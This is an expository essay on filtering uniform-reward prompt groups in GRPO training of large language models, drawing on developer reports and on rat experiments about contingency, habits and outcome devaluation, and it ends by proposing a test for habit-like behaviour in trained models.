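Shopee's developers tried to avoid discarding rollouts when they trained CompassMax-V3-Thinking, a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. In *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), they describe removing prompts that smaller models consistently solved, then increasing the number of rollouts per prompt. The extra rollouts cut the share of uniform groups by 17%. It is unclear whether this means 17 percentage points or 17% of the original share.

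Using larger groups is an inefficient way to get mixed groups. By the Big-Math figures, going from eight rollouts per group to 16 lowers the share of uniform groups from 44% to 32%, but raises the average number of rollouts per mixed group from about 14 to 24. Some of the extra compute is useful, because larger groups give a less noisy comparison.

The developers also added penalties for length and repetition. About 5% of groups still had identical rewards, and the developers handled these with RL-ZVP, a method from Le and colleagues that rewards or penalizes tokens according to entropy. The 5% isn't comparable with the shares in the earlier tables, because the penalties create reward differences in groups that would otherwise have identical rewards.

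### Reported benefits

Several developers say that filtering helped. NAVER's *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes substantial benefits from filtering during training, even after a screen had removed prompts that were too easy or too hard. This fits the evidence that screens become outdated. *Olmo 3* reports that active sampling made training significantly more stable and kept the effective batch from shrinking. The second effect follows directly from refilling the batch.

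The OmniFysics developers estimate that their screen saved 2,688 GPU-hours by avoiding training on rejected prompts. This estimate doesn't show that the resulting model is as good as one trained on all the prompts.

NVIDIA tested its difficulty-based curriculum more directly for *Nemotron 3 Nano* by comparing it with random sampling, starting from the same intermediate model and keeping the mix of subjects fixed. It found that the curriculum gave stable learning across subjects. This supports choosing prompts by difficulty, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing always-solved prompts.

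*Magistral* reports an experiment that trained a 3B model with batches of different sizes. Performance after a given number of prompts was very similar, provided the batches were large enough and the system made one update per batch. If refilling a batch helps mainly by making it larger, this result suggests that refilling brings little gain per rollout. Controlled tests by Khatri and colleagues were more favorable to large batches, which slowed early progress but raised the estimated performance ceiling.

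The second experiment tried to reduce the number of uniform groups. Programming problems often produced groups in which every solution failed, so the developers gave partial credit for the share of tests passed. Compared with all-or-nothing rewards, over 250 steps with a 24B model, partial credit led the system to discard a third as much data and train faster, but the final model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The developers suspect that partial credit rewarded some incorrect solutions for the wrong reasons.

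## Animal experiments on contingency and what they can say about filtering

Rats press a lever less when food also arrives without pressing, because they learn from the free food. Always-solved prompts resemble free food, but GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect that dropping these prompts would strengthen useful behavior.

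### Actions and habits

A rat that presses a lever for food may be acting to get the food or out of habit. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it rests on a belief that the action causes an outcome and a desire for that outcome. A habit is a response that the surroundings trigger because it was rewarded there before. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, trace the idea of habit to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, under which reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response, and the animal keeps no record of what the reward was.

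Goal-directed and habitual pressing look the same, so experimenters use outcome devaluation to tell them apart. Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of pellet, sugar or grain, and gave them the other type free. They then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the two types, until they refused it. When the lever was returned, it delivered no food, so the rats could rely only on what they had learned in training. Rats that had learned to refuse the pellet they had pressed for pressed less than those that had learned to refuse the free one, so their pressing was goal-directed.

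The belief that pressing causes food should weaken once food is just as likely without pressing, but an animal acting out of habit may not respond to that change. Lowering the contingency, called contingency degradation, is therefore another possible test for habits, though probably a weaker one than devaluation. Molinero and colleagues concluded from their key-pressing experiment that contingency degradation fails to detect habits in humans.

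### Rewards that arrive without pressing

Hammond (1980), in *The Effect of Contingency upon the Appetitive Conditioning of Free-Operant Behavior*, trained 57 rats to press a lever for water and set the chance of reward second by second. The first press in any second earned water with a fixed probability. Hammond varied the probability that water would arrive after a second without a press.

All the rats started with a high positive contingency. Hammond then moved them to a lower positive, zero or negative one, and their pressing declined accordingly. At zero contingency, a press still earned water as often as before, so the decline was not extinction, the loss of a response that no longer earns anything.

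Perez and Dickinson point out that free rewards could also reduce pressing because they take time to consume. Balleine and Dickinson (1998) controlled for this by using two foods. Their rats earned one food with a probability of 0.05 per press. The experimenters then added free food, with a probability of 0.05 in each second without a press. Rats pressed more if the free food differed from the food they earned. Pressing still affected which food those rats received, but it made no difference for rats whose free and earned foods were the same.

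| Condition | Chance of the earned food after a press | Chance of the same food without a press | Contingency | Most similar prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | Sometimes solved |
| Free food of the same kind | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | Always solved |
| Free food of another kind | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | None |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never solved |

Contingency is zero both in extinction, when rewards stop, and in degradation, when the same food keeps coming whether or not the animal responds. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* tested the two conditions separately in people. Participants pressed a key for money in two-minute blocks of high contingency, degradation or extinction. After each block, they judged how far pressing had caused the rewards.

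### Ratio and interval schedules

A ratio schedule rewards some fraction of presses, however quickly they come. An interval schedule rewards the first press after a delay, and presses before then earn nothing. Perez and Dickinson compare the ratio schedule to foraging from a source that never runs out, and the interval schedule to collecting nectar, which takes time to regenerate. They describe the reward rate Y at a press rate B as

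$$\text{ratio: } Y = nB \qquad\qquad \text{interval: } Y = \frac{B}{tB + a}$$

Here n is the chance that a press produces a reward, t is the average interval, and a depends on the animal's pattern of pressing. If a ratio schedule rewards one press in 20, an animal that goes from 30 to 60 presses a minute doubles its rewards from 1.5 to 3 a minute. On a one-minute interval schedule with a = 1, the same increase in pressing raises rewards only from 0.97 to 0.98 a minute.

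Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) tested whether the schedule affects how habitual pressing becomes. Ratio-trained rats press faster, so a simple comparison would also have varied how much food the rats received. The researchers avoided this by pairing rats across schedules. In one comparison, each ratio-trained rat had the same chance of food per press as an interval-trained partner. In the other, each interval-trained rat received food as many times per minute as a ratio-trained partner.

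The experimenters then devalued the food by pairing it with illness. Perez and Dickinson report that ratio-trained rats pressed less afterward in both comparisons, while interval-trained rats did not. Neither the probability that a press earned food nor the amount of food per minute can explain both results. Several laboratories have since replicated the effect of the schedule on rats' response to devaluation.

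### The rate-correlation account

Perez and Dickinson explain the difference by the correlation between how fast an animal responds and how often reward arrives. In their simulations, an animal remembers 20 periods of 20 seconds each. It computes

$$r_{bo} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(b, o)}{s_b\, s_o}$$

where b is the number of presses in a period, o is the number of rewards, and s_b and s_o are their standard deviations. A higher correlation gives more goal-directed pressing.

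A habit system works alongside the goal-directed one. It strengthens pressing after a rewarded press and weakens it after an unrewarded one, in proportion to how surprising the result was. If h is the strength of the habit and g is the strength of the goal-directed system, the surprise is 1 − (h + g) after a reward and −(h + g) without one. The sum h + g also determines how often the animal presses.

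The model accounts for a good range of results. With long training, a rat presses at a steadier rate, which leaves less variation for detecting a correlation, and its pressing becomes habitual. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) found that rats trained on two levers for two different foods stayed goal-directed after 20 sessions on interval schedules, while rats with one lever did not. Moving between levers keeps the rate of pressing on each one varied. People also seem to respond to the correlation. In *Instrumental behavior in humans is sensitive to the correlation*, participants worked faster on ratio than on interval schedules even when the experimenters matched the probability or rate of reward. However, that experiment measured how fast participants responded, not whether their responding was goal-directed.

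The most direct test went against the account. In *Goal-directed control on interval schedules does not depend on the action-outcome correlation*, Garr, Bushra and colleagues (2019) varied the correlation among rats that were all on interval schedules. Rats on schedules with frequent rewards were goal-directed whether the correlation was strong or weak, while those on schedules with fewer rewards appeared habitual either way. With extensive training, rats on these interval schedules became goal-directed, the opposite of what is usually expected. Garr and colleagues suggest looking instead at how uncertain reward timing is, how closely reward follows the response, and how likely reward is.

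Interval schedules with a fixed delay have much the same overall relation between pressing and reward as those with a variable delay, yet DeRusso and colleagues (2010) found that only the fixed kind kept animals goal-directed after long training. *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* treats this as evidence against the correlation account. Perez and Dickinson reply that animals on a fixed delay pause after each reward and press faster as the next one approaches, so they still experience a moment-to-moment correlation between pressing and reward. This is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test, because the correlation then depends on the animal's behavior as well as the schedule.

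The amount of training and the frequency of reward also have inconsistent effects. Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained rats on a one-minute interval schedule and found them sensitive to devaluation after eight days, but not after two or 16. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, rats with two levers became habitual when rewards were frequent and stayed goal-directed when they were sparse, the opposite of the pattern in Garr and colleagues' experiments. That paper still defends the correlation account, on the grounds that a short delay between response and reward works by strengthening the correlation. The effect of ratio schedules on devaluation is better established than the reason for it, so the correlation account is a weak basis for predictions about language models.

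### GRPO and the two learning systems

GRPO computes something close to Perez and Dickinson's correlation, but across rollouts instead of periods of time. Take the earlier example of a model that checks its work in a fraction q of its rollouts. For a large group, dividing the covariance of reward and checking by the standard deviation of the rewards gives an average step of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,B)}{\sigma} = \varphi\,\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

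where φ is the correlation between checking and reward.

Scott (1982), in *A Model of Response-Reinforcer Contingency*, used this same φ to measure contingency in rats. Scott objected that a difference between two probabilities can mislead when the animal's response rate is uncontrolled, since a rat that responds on every trial never finds out what happens when it doesn't. Scott therefore trained rats to push a joystick toward a target using percentile schedules, which control the probability that a response meets the criterion for reward. In three experiments, a higher φ made the training more effective.

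Scott's objection also applies to a model that checks its work in every rollout. The factor √(q(1 − q)) is then zero, and the group contains no evidence about what checking contributes. Filtering by reward can't fix this, because a group with four correct rollouts out of eight passes the filter even if all eight checked.

Perez and Dickinson's correlation is undefined when an animal's memory contains no rewards, much as GRPO's advantage becomes 0/0 in an all-wrong group. In their theory, the goal-directed strength then keeps its last value, just as the all-wrong group leaves the language model unchanged. An experiment with rats gives some support to the idea that this strength persists. Rescorla (1993) extinguished one of two trained responses, restored it with a different food, and found that devaluing the original food still reduced that response about as much as the other one.

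But rats do stop pressing in extinction, when presses no longer earn a reward. In Perez and Dickinson's model, they stop because repeated unrewarded presses eventually make the habit system inhibitory. GRPO's reward term has no such second process, so a never-solved prompt doesn't make any sampled answer less likely. Plain Reinforce with a reward of −1 for wrong answers is closer to a rat in this respect, since every failure makes the sampled answer less likely.

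GRPO has a more basic mismatch with Perez and Dickinson's theory, in which the goal-directed system, not the habit system, responds to contingency. GRPO's update responds to contingency, but like Thorndike's law of effect, it uses the reward to strengthen a response and then discards the reward. The language model never receives the reward as an input, whereas a rat tastes the food. Evidence that training follows contingency is therefore not evidence that the trained model acts for the sake of an outcome.

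### Free food and always-solved prompts

In Hammond's experiment, free and earned water arrived in the same setting, so the rat had to work out from the mixture whether pressing mattered. An always-solved prompt is a separate setting that the model can recognize from its text. A closer animal equivalent would be a light that comes on whenever water is free. Rats can learn from such signals. Colwill and Rescorla (1991) trained rats to make two responses that earned different foods, and which response earned which food depended on which of two stimuli was present. After one food lost its value, the rats adjusted their responses correctly.

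Rollouts also run in parallel from the same starting point, so no attempt affects the reward for another. A rat makes one attempt at a time, and each attempt can change its hunger, its knowledge and, on an interval schedule, the chance that the next press is rewarded. A group of rollouts therefore gives a cleaner comparison than a rat's successive attempts, even before any filtering.

A verifier resembles a ratio schedule in that it rewards every correct answer, with no delay before the next one can earn a reward. But GRPO's updates are strongest when half the group is correct, so more success can weaken the training signal. The resemblance is therefore not enough to assume that results from ratio-trained rats apply to GRPO.

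The filter also acts after the outcomes are known, whereas an experimenter who stops giving free water can't erase the rat's memory of what it has already drunk. Ending the free water would change what the rat learns, but under GRPO the trials that the filter discards would have had no effect through the reward anyway.

Free food is a better comparison for a learner with no baseline, because that learner reinforces whatever it happened to do on an always-solved prompt. Skinner (1948) gave eight pigeons food every 15 seconds regardless of their behavior. Six developed odd, repetitive movements, which Skinner attributed to accidental reinforcement. Scott notes that Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) could not replicate this. Their pigeons ended up pecking just before the food arrived, although other behaviors had coincided with food more often early in training, so even in pigeons reward does not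 simply strengthen whatever came before it.

The results for Reinforce also fit the comparison poorly. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, dropping all-wrong groups helped most, but if unearned reward were the main problem, dropping all-correct groups should have helped most.

### Testing a filtered model for habits

The filtering experiments, from *DAPO* to the equal-compute runs of Singh and colleagues, compared outcomes such as accuracy, training speed, stability and variety of answers. None tested whether the trained model's behavior was goal-directed or habitual, so they don't show whether filtering makes a model less habitual.

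An experimenter could adapt outcome devaluation to test whether filtering affects habit formation. The experimenter would train two copies of a model, one with the filter and one without, on prompts that state why a behavior is useful. For example, the prompts might say that a reviewer rejects any answer without a written check. After training, the experimenter would freeze the parameters and change the prompt to say that the reviewer now ignores checks and that extra text costs money. A model that kept writing checks would show something like a habit. Freezing the parameters serves the same purpose as withholding food in the rats' test, because it prevents the model from learning during the test.

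The starting model would need the same test, since it may already follow such instructions well or badly. The experimenter should record both the model's behavior and its statements about the reviewer, because knowledge and behavior can differ, as they did in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. If the filter drops only uniform groups under GRPO, and both runs have tuned learning rates, the earlier mathematics gives little reason to expect a difference between the runs. A difference is more likely with a pass-rate band or a method without a baseline, because in those cases the filter changes what the model learns.
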